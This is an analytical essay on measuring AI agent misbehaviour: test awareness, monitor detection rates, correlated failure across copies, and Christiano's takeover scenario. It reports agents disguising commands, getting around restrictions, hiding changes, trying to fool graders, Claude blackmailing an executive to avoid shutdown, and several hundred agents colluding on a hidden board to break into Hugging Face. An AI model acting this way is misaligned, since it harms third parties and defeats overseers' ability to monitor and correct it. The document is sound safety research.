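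Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts gives predictions only for disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The simulation was worse at predicting the size of changes, and on average did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the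 real product. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Deployment conditions are harder to reproduce for agents, because the results of their tool calls depend on systems outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original record and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A GPT-5.4 judge asked to tell real runs from simulated ones was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

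OpenAI says it has used results from these simulations to decide how to release models. But the rule of three still applies, so a million simulated conversations without a failure would only establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A sample of that size has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which would help only where old conversations contain the risky situations. If a new model can run a company's payroll and the old one couldn't, past conversations can't be used to test how the new one behaves with access to the bank account.

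### When the model recognises the test

More samples don't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

AI models can usually recognise a test easily. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployments looked much more like real use. All three of the researchers' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

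There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they spot a test, rather than only identifying it when asked. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and removing such reasoning could increase covert actions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) questions how much training against scheming helps. This training reduced covert behaviour in OpenAI's tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

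This could greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its test tasks and never defects in those. Then only 3 million of 300 million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the task is real. Those trials support an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate, 100 times weaker than the one in 100 million that the full count appears to support. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it measures the probability of a bad answer in the given context, and that context still looks like a test.

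Developers can check a model's reasoning for explicit signs of test awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. It finds similar levels in all but the jailbreak test. The report adds that a model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it.

More realistic tests can remove many of the clues that a model is being tested, but perhaps not all. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, even if the details are convincing. Replaying real conversations doesn't solve this problem, because there are none to replay until people delegate such tasks to models.

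## How often have deployed agents been caught misbehaving?

Deployed agents do real tasks, and far more of them than any test can include. OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI monitors to check their staff's use of agents, and have published some of the results. METR has collected individual incidents from several companies.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of internal monitoring. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations among the tens of millions of trajectories triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

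The monitor is a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI describes agents that disguised commands by encoding them, called other versions of themselves to get around a restriction, and tried to upload files to the public internet. In another case, an automated script prompted an agent for the time hundreds of times, until the agent began replying with instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, in which case it might not count as defection. In general, OpenAI found agents too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but saw no sign of goals beyond the task, such as self-preservation. Working around a known restriction is defection even if the agent does it only to finish a task.

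If the total was 30 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts is about one per 30,000 trajectories. The rate of defection could be higher or lower, because the alerts include the red-teaming and leave out anything the monitor missed or graded as less serious. OpenAI also says that under 0.1% of its coding traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, is not monitored. With 30 million monitored trajectories, that could mean up to 30,000 unmonitored ones, and unusual setups may well carry unusual risks.

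### What zero severe cases can establish

If the monitor catches every severe case, zero severe cases in 30 million trajectories give a 95% upper bound on their rate of one in 10 million, by the rule of three. At that rate, a billion trajectories would include about 100 severe cases.

Suppose the monitor catches only a fraction d of severe cases. If the true rate of severe cases is p, a trajectory has a p × d chance of producing a severe alert, so n trajectories without one give an upper bound of about 3/(n × d) on p.

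| Share of severe cases caught | Upper bound on the rate | Severe cases allowed in a billion trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

OpenAI's evidence on d is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. An agent that hides its actions well enough to fool the monitor would probably fool the employee too, so the case would be missing from both lists.

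Anthropic's tests of its own monitor suggest that d can vary widely with the kind of misbehaviour. In the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the newer version of one monitor caught every transcript in a set invented to show dangerous or scheming behaviour, and 87% of a harder set. When the testers placed the harder cases between two long stretches of harmless work, it caught 32%. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to beat the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used their best strategy. Anthropic considers the 32% test less realistic, because in practice the monitor runs many times over one transcript, and it doubts that current models would find the METR staff member's strategy unaided. Both points seem reasonable for now. But if the monitor cannot detect some kind of misbehaviour, a clean record puts no upper bound on how often it happens.

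The rule of three also assumes that the 30 million trajectories are independent. If severe defections happen only under a shared condition that arises one day in a thousand, there is an 86% chance that a five-month record includes no such day, however many trajectories the company runs.

### Anthropic's rates and what they cover

*Alignment Risk Update* concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first used internally and then released to a small group of customers. The update covers actions that violate Anthropic's published principles for its models or are otherwise plainly undesirable, but not honest mistakes or misuse. This category is close to defection, although it also includes harm that the model causes unintentionally through a misaligned action.

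*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes a new model's abilities and behaviour), lists what the company's monitoring found. Getting around a restriction and raising the permissions of a *subagent* (an agent that another agent starts) each occurred in under 0.01% of completions, or one in 10,000. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in under 0.0002%, or two in a million. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

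A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one trajectory. Suppose a trajectory contains 100 completions. An incident rate of one in 10,000 completions would then affect about 1% of trajectories if the incidents were spread out, and far fewer if they were clustered in the same trajectories. These percentages therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's alerts.

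Anthropic's monitors also flag far more cases than researchers confirm. One version flagged 0.3% of the internal traffic it checked, and a later version flagged 1%. A second stage of filtering discards 95% of these flags, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. Most of the discarded flags are presumably false alarms, but Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the second stage did not pass either incident on to a researcher, although the monitor had flagged both. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in later tests the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real cases.

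The percentages quoted from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are mainly shares of traffic checked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, reports that the monitor that sees both the prompt and the response checks 25% of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of everything else. Anthropic also monitors all responses that include reasoning from its most common agent software, so the main coding tools are watched much more closely than the rest.

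Checking only a sample of trajectories loosens the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour, just as poor detection does. If a company checked 0.2% of 30 million trajectories, it would look at 60,000, and finding no misbehaviour would support an upper bound of only one in 20,000.

The August report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it said its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic gives no frequency for either rating.

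### Incidents that the monitors missed

The August report also describes a case in which an employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and they might not have noticed if the subagent had copied a file instead. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

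Anthropic began a larger search in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. That search missed one set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts from tests, training and subagent logs. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

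In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The four incidents comprise seven runs, because one happened four times in the same test. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The first search found six of the seven in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times higher, although it covers almost the same events, because the 481 million transcripts include a great deal of work unrelated to hacking. The smaller denominator is therefore better for estimating the risk of similar tests. Neither rate is much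 use for estimating the risk in ordinary office work, where nobody asks the agent to attack anything.

It is also unclear how many of the seven runs count as defection. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that Mythos 5 had been reasoning in a biased way. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, which was reckless but may have been an honest mistake.

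Monitors can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down.

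For evidence on motive, METR compiled cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where METR chose the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Twenty-four come from public documents, and only two came privately from companies that took part. The list is therefore not a count of incidents at the four companies, and it has no denominator from which to calculate a rate.

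Twenty-five of the incidents involved both deception and *overreach*, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

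None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. These cases are not a reliable guide to misbehaviour in general, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

### Why the figures can't be pooled

| Setting | What investigators counted | Number or rate | Denominator |
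|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000, many from red-teaming | Tens of millions of trajectories |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Highest-severity alerts | 0 | The same trajectories |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Getting around a restriction | Under 1 in 10,000 | Completions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 2 in a million | Completions |
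| Anthropic's scan of tests, training and subagent logs | Runs with unauthorised access to real systems | 7 | 481 million transcripts |
| A UK AI Security Institute hacking test | Runs with unauthorised action against real targets | 10 | 122 runs |
| METR's catalogue | Acts clearly against a user's intentions | 44 | None |

The security blog describes the UK test, in which the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In the worst run, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve its own change. An 8% rate on a task like this is alarming, but an ordinary fleet does hardly any work like it.

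Even with the same denominators, OpenAI and METR would define severity differently. OpenAI's highest level is for behaviour such as coherent scheming, while METR grades an incident by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it. An agent that breaks into a real company to finish an exercise, with no hidden aim, could score high for overreach on METR's scale without counting as a schemer on OpenAI's.

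Companies also decide what to publish. Of METR's 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google or Meta, which may only mean that those companies publish less. Adding up the published incidents would therefore make the companies that disclose the most look worse. The companies in METR's assessment could also redact the private information they had shared, and until they approved its release, they could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

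Some cases are never recorded, so they can't be published. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, for eleven months, switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Those filters look for misuse, but the same fault in a monitor for agent misbehaviour would result in zero recorded incidents, however many occurred.

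### Has the rate changed as use grew?

None of these sources tracks a rate using the same definition and monitor as the number of agents grows. Anthropic's flagged traffic rose from 0.3% to 1%, but the company changed the monitor in between so that it reasoned before giving a verdict, and the rise may not reflect a change in behaviour. More such breaks in the data are likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had mostly reviewed test transcripts by sampling them afterwards, and that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It will probably find more incidents now even if its models behave as before.

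There is better evidence that the rate changes from one model to the next. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Misalignment per message also declined in the study of 20,574 coding sessions, though that study also counted ordinary errors. Neither result separates the effect of better models from the effect of wider use.

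Risk may not fall even if the rate of misbehaviour does. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but judged its overall risk higher than that of earlier models, because it was more capable and staff let it work with more access and less supervision. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs.

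A developer that keeps its transcripts could measure the trend directly by running the same monitor on a random sample from each month and dividing the number of confirmed cases by the number of transcripts sampled. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests that searches this large are practical.

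## Do copies of the same model misbehave at the same time?

A random sample of transcripts from each month can show whether the average defection rate is changing, but it could easily miss a single day when hundreds of copies defect together. The likelihood of such days depends on what the copies have in common.

### What copies share without any contact

Every copy shares any flaw in the model's weights, but that alone doesn't make copies misbehave at the same time. Suppose the flaw makes the model defect whenever a tight deadline coincides with a broken approval form, which happens by chance in one session in a million. The customers who run into this combination are unrelated, so the defections are spread out over time, just as they would be with independent copies.

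For many copies to defect on the same day, something has to put them in a similar situation at once. The developer might add a badly worded line to the system prompt or replace the model overnight with an updated version. The approval form might break for every customer on the same morning. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives two examples of shared environments, a common website and the code repository that all of an AI developer's internal agents work in. If a feature of such an environment brings out misbehaviour, every agent working there may encounter it.

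How many of those agents defect depends on the elicitation probability in that situation, which can be high. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that probability was about 80%, so if a thousand copies had faced that situation on one day, about 800 would probably have taken a severely harmful action.

Copies in the same situation can also go wrong in different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer every time, and variance, the scatter among different answers. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. If misbehaviour follows the same pattern, a shared trigger might cause many copies to misbehave on the same day but in different ways. This would reduce the risk of harms that require hundreds of identical actions, such as withdrawals from one bank,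 but a company's security team might still have to deal with hundreds of different incidents at once.

### Two fleets with the same average rate

Suppose two fleets of a million instances each average one defection per million instance-days, or one a day. In the first, the copies are independent, and the chance of at least one defection on a given day is 63%. In the second, the copies are perfectly correlated, so on any given day either all of them defect or none do. The chance that all of them defect is one in a million, but that would mean a million defections, so the average is still one a day.

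Over ten years, the first fleet's operator would see about 3,650 defections, probably six of them on the worst day, while the second fleet's operator would have a 99.6% chance of seeing none.

Real fleets presumably lie in between. Suppose that each copy has a one in 2 million chance of defecting on an ordinary day, but that on one day in a thousand a trigger raises every copy's chance to one in 2,000. The fleet then averages half a defection on an ordinary day and about 500 on a trigger day, so the long-run average is still about one a day (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 500 ≈ 1).

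| Fleet of a million | Independent | Rare trigger | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected defections a day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one on a given day | 63% | 39% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of at least 100 on a given day | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 defections | about 500 | none |

The fleet with the rare trigger is a thousand times more likely to cause a harm that takes a hundred defectors than the fleet that fails all at once. Perfect correlation puts all the expected defections into one extremely rare day, when there are 10,000 times as many defectors as the harm requires. By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of defections is λ, the chance of k or more is at most λ/k, however the copies are correlated. With one defection expected a day, a harm that takes a hundred therefore has a daily probability of at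 most 1%.

Comparing pairs of copies would hardly reveal the trigger. If one copy defects, the chance that a given other copy defects on the same day is about 1 in 4,000. The correlation coefficient between two copies is about 0.00025, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always act alike.

Something similar happens with ordinary errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared the answers of 67 different models to 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.6%. With so few shared failures, the true share could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction. So estimates based on pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together.

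An operator could instead count defections per day and divide the variance of those counts by their mean. The ratio is about 1 for independent copies and about 250 for the fleet with the rare trigger. But a year of data has a 69% chance of containing no trigger day. In that case the ratio would be close to 1, and the operator would estimate the average rate at half its true value.

If each fleet becomes ten times larger and the rates stay the same, the independent fleet produces ten defections a day instead of one. The all-or-none fleet and the fleet with the rare trigger have bad days no more often than before, but ten times as many copies defect on each one. For the all-or-none fleet, that means a one-in-a-million chance each day of ten million defections.

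The probability of a harm that requires a hundred defectors therefore rises abruptly as the number of copies grows, then levels off. With 100,000 copies, a trigger day produces about 50 defectors, and the harm almost never happens. With 300,000 copies, it happens on almost every trigger day. Increasing the number to ten million barely changes how often the harm occurs, though it could make each occurrence much worse.

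### How alike AI systems will be

The trigger might also affect systems built on other models, if those models are similar enough. AI safety researchers have debated how *homogeneous* the world's advanced AI systems will be, and in particular whether they will either all be aligned or all be misaligned.

One argument for expecting deployed models to be similar is that training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so running more copies of an existing model is cheaper than training a new one for each job. Most organisations will rent an existing model. The few that train their own will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers also use existing models to help build new ones, which could pass on a flaw. A historical parallel is the fighter planes of the Second World War, which were broadly similar on all sides. There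 are exceptions, such as the Manhattan Project, which developed two quite different atomic bombs because nobody was sure which would work.

Sceptics question how alike the systems will be, since two companies can use the same algorithms but *fine-tune* their models (train them further for particular uses) on different data, and alignment may depend heavily on that step. Defenders reply that fine-tuning a very general model mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. This reply assumes that the model has stable aims across tasks, which is part of the disagreement.

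The available evidence concerns models' errors rather than their aims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites work by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, who found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A group of models from several suppliers may therefore be less diverse than it appears. According to Stein, some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few large language models. They may also need to check how similarly those models behave.

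Failures that look different can also have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem for which 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 distinct patterns. Most of the patterns came from the same mistake of relying on a general rule of thumb instead of working out the structure of the input. Differences like these could also mislead people investigating defection. If one agent rewrites a failing test and another deletes an error log, these look like separate problems, but both agents may have been reacting to the same impossible deadline.

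### Whether small failures would come first

If systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, there may be no small failures to warn people of a large one. Deceptive systems that share the same aims could all behave well until defecting had a good chance of succeeding, and then defect at the same time.

The sceptics list several ways a warning could still come. A misaligned system might try something and get caught because it isn't competent enough, or gamble on a poor plan because its developer is about to replace it. Researchers might demonstrate its misalignment in a laboratory, or another AI system might expose it. Homogeneity mainly rules out exposure by another AI system, since a system with the same aims has no reason to inform on the first. The defenders think homogeneity also makes a desperate gamble less likely, because a system loses little by being replaced if its successor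 will share its aims.

Human behaviour gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that AI systems would deceive us in small ways before seriously attempting to take over. People often deceive one another in small ways long before anyone is in a position to seize a country, so we might expect the same of AI systems. But sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown gradually. Similarly, if AI systems become good at deception, and at judging whether they would succeed, before they are able to take over, their first serious attempt may work.

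Since then, there have been many small failures. Agents have disguised commands, worked around restrictions and broken into real companies during tests. This is evidence against any claim that misalignment will stay hidden until it is too late. But these agents were mostly trying to finish a task, so we can learn little from their behaviour about how a system would act if it were waiting for an opportunity.

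### Christiano's argument for simultaneous failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how AI systems could misbehave at the same time even if they aren't copies of one model. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he warned of a "correlated automation failure" too large for people to recover from. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on 26 February 2023.

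The talk describes a hypothetical future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one of them misbehaves, the others can stop it or alert people. Trying to take over alone is then a losing strategy, so even a misaligned system behaves well. But if enough systems are misaligned, they could take over by acting together. Each misaligned system then has reason to join in if, and only if, it expects the others to.

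Suppose that 10,000 AI systems could seize control if 3,000 of them acted together, and that each would act only if it expected at least 3,000 others to do so. None will act if none expects the others to, and all will act if all expect it. Both situations are stable, but a shock can push the systems from one to the other. Christiano gives the example of a war, which would make it harder for people to notice and correct strange behaviour. Some systems might then act, making human control look weaker and leading others to join. The systems could also signal one another to act, but the argument doesn't require them to communicate.

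Here the common cause is an opportunity to misbehave, rather than a faulty update. Nobody can observe how the systems respond to such an opportunity until it arises, so years of good behaviour would be consistent both with aligned systems and with misaligned ones that had never had a realistic chance.

Correcting small failures could even make things worse. If developers train systems not to misbehave in ways that people can detect and reverse, the systems may learn to behave well, or they may learn that only a much larger attempt is worth making. Christiano doesn't know which they would learn. *What failure looks like* similarly argues that a society good at stopping small failures early may never experience a medium-sized one that would lead it to take expensive precautions.

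Christiano called these outcomes fairly plausible rather than very likely, giving them probabilities in the "tens of percent". He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system of early 2023 had turned against them at once. That reassurance is out of date because agents now do much more work, though they are still far from running most of the economy.

### What could break the correlation

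Copies have different histories, which may affect what they want. *AI identity is not tied to its model* questions the common picture of a model's copies acting as a single being. If there were millions of copies of you, each with its own life and memories, you might not regard them all as yourself. Even copies with identical goals can conflict if each copy's goal refers to itself, as when two copies each want the highest score for their own work.

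This objection is stronger against planned cooperation than against Christiano's argument, which doesn't require the systems to be loyal to one another. Even rivals may loot the same shop during a blackout, because each expects the police to be busy.

Differences in opportunity are a more serious obstacle to simultaneous misbehaviour. An instance drafting a school newsletter has no access to anything important and probably doesn't know that a crisis is under way. Suppose a million copies would all defect if they saw a good chance, but only one in a thousand has the necessary access, and only one in ten of those recognises the chance. Then only 100 copies would act, which is enough to cause a harm that takes a hundred defectors but not one that takes thousands.

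Whether copies misbehave at the same time also depends on their goals. Christiano says that systems whose goals would be met by controlling their own computer for 30 seconds would have no reason to wait for the others. People would then see many small, local failures, which would be valuable evidence as long as developers didn't just train the systems to stop showing them.

### Goals held in every context and misbehaviour that a context triggers

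Many copies of a model could misbehave at the same time for either of two reasons, and each requires different evidence. The model might have a harmful goal in every context, such as copying itself beyond its developer's control, and look for chances to pursue it whether it was fixing code or answering a customer. Alternatively, it might have no such goal but misbehave when a particular situation leads it to.

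A goal that a model holds in every context is a property of its weights, so either all the copies have it or none do. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its model has such a goal, it takes that risk once, when it releases the model. In the all-or-none fleet, by contrast, there is a new chance of misbehaviour every day. A year of good behaviour from a million copies is much weaker evidence that the goal is absent than 365 million independent trials would be, because all the copies may have the same reason to wait before acting on it.

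The published evidence on such goals is fairly reassuring about current models. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also argues that its models have no coherent dangerous goals, and describes their context-dependent misalignment as limited. Neither OpenAI's internal monitoring nor METR's catalogue of incidents showed agents taking serious steps towards long-term power. However, this evidence is weakened by the fact that a model with such a goal would have a strong reason to hide it, especially when it recognised a test.

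Much more direct evidence exists for misbehaviour triggered by context. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that day. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios and found similar misbehaviour in models that normally refuse harmful requests. The scenarios were artificial, but the results suggest that the same situation can trigger misbehaviour even in models trained by different companies.

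Developers can train a model to behave better in a known situation, but it may still misbehave in others. Anthropic reported in a 2026 follow-up that developers had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The follow-up also describes four new kinds of failure, with examples such as an agent altering records and another hiding a code change.

During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in 2026, many agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. The agents had exchanged messages on a hidden message board, so the case doesn't show how they would have behaved separately. But Anderson notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They were also all working under the same unusual conditions, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were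 less likely to refuse hacking tasks. A common cause may therefore have started the misbehaviour before the messages spread it.

The distinction between the two kinds of misalignment could also fail to hold. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests that a model could change its aims after thinking for longer than it ever did in testing, much as a busy person might reconsider their career during a few weeks off. This could happen to many or most copies at about the same time, even if they had no contact with each other. The argument is speculative, but developers could test part of it by running many copies for weeks and checking whether their behaviour changes in the same direction.

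Anderson argues that many agents could suddenly fail even if evidence suggests that they have no misaligned goal they hold in every context, because a shared environment could trigger misbehaviour in agents that had no such goal the day before. He considers this less dangerous than coordinated scheming, but thinks AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate it. He also says Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledges context-dependent misalignment but underestimates the risk of very widespread failures. The evidence so far can't settle this disagreement. Experiments have measured how often a model misbehaves in a given bad situation, but nobody has published an estimate of how often such a situation reaches thousands of copies at once.

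## What changes when copies can influence one another?

If copies can exchange messages, one copy's misbehaviour can make others more likely to misbehave, even when nothing else in their situation changes. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another, and in July several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face's systems together. OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts on 26 August, OpenAI in a technical report and METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's account, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

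### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents often need standard software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from a shared internal store. On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that needed documents it couldn't access. While trying to reach the internet through the package store, it happened to write a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own.

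Training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. Serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Every copy of that model therefore started the July tests with the same tendency to look for other agents.

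On 7 July, OpenAI began several large runs of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's own attempts, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible went to the package store and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents could read the name and replied by creating folders of their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board.

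### From cheating to an attack

The agents soon worked out how the test generated its secret strings, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the string in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader. OpenAI wasn't using one, and according to METR, the agents could have submitted their answers for a perfect score.

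The agents organised this work among themselves. One agent with a large remaining budget gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks but give the rest useful information.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the internet. The next day it found a way to extract confidential data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. They ran their own programs on 41 of the company's servers, took control of parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why,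 but suspects some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Who joined and who declined

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the exact number is secret. If there were 20,000, 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack; with 80,000, the figures are 1.5% and 0.9%. Either way, the great majority never used this board, even though the test gave agents strong reasons to cheat.

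By contrast, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed that the attack worked.

The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to a whole fleet, since these agents had mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Their reasons for joining also suggest that persuasion played a limited part. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were seeking information about the grader or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help other agents. So most were pursuing a goal they already had, and other agents had given them a new way to pursue it. But seeing others take part also helped some agents overcome their doubts.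 One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but kept using its stolen access. Agents could also restrain one another. One agent with access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative.

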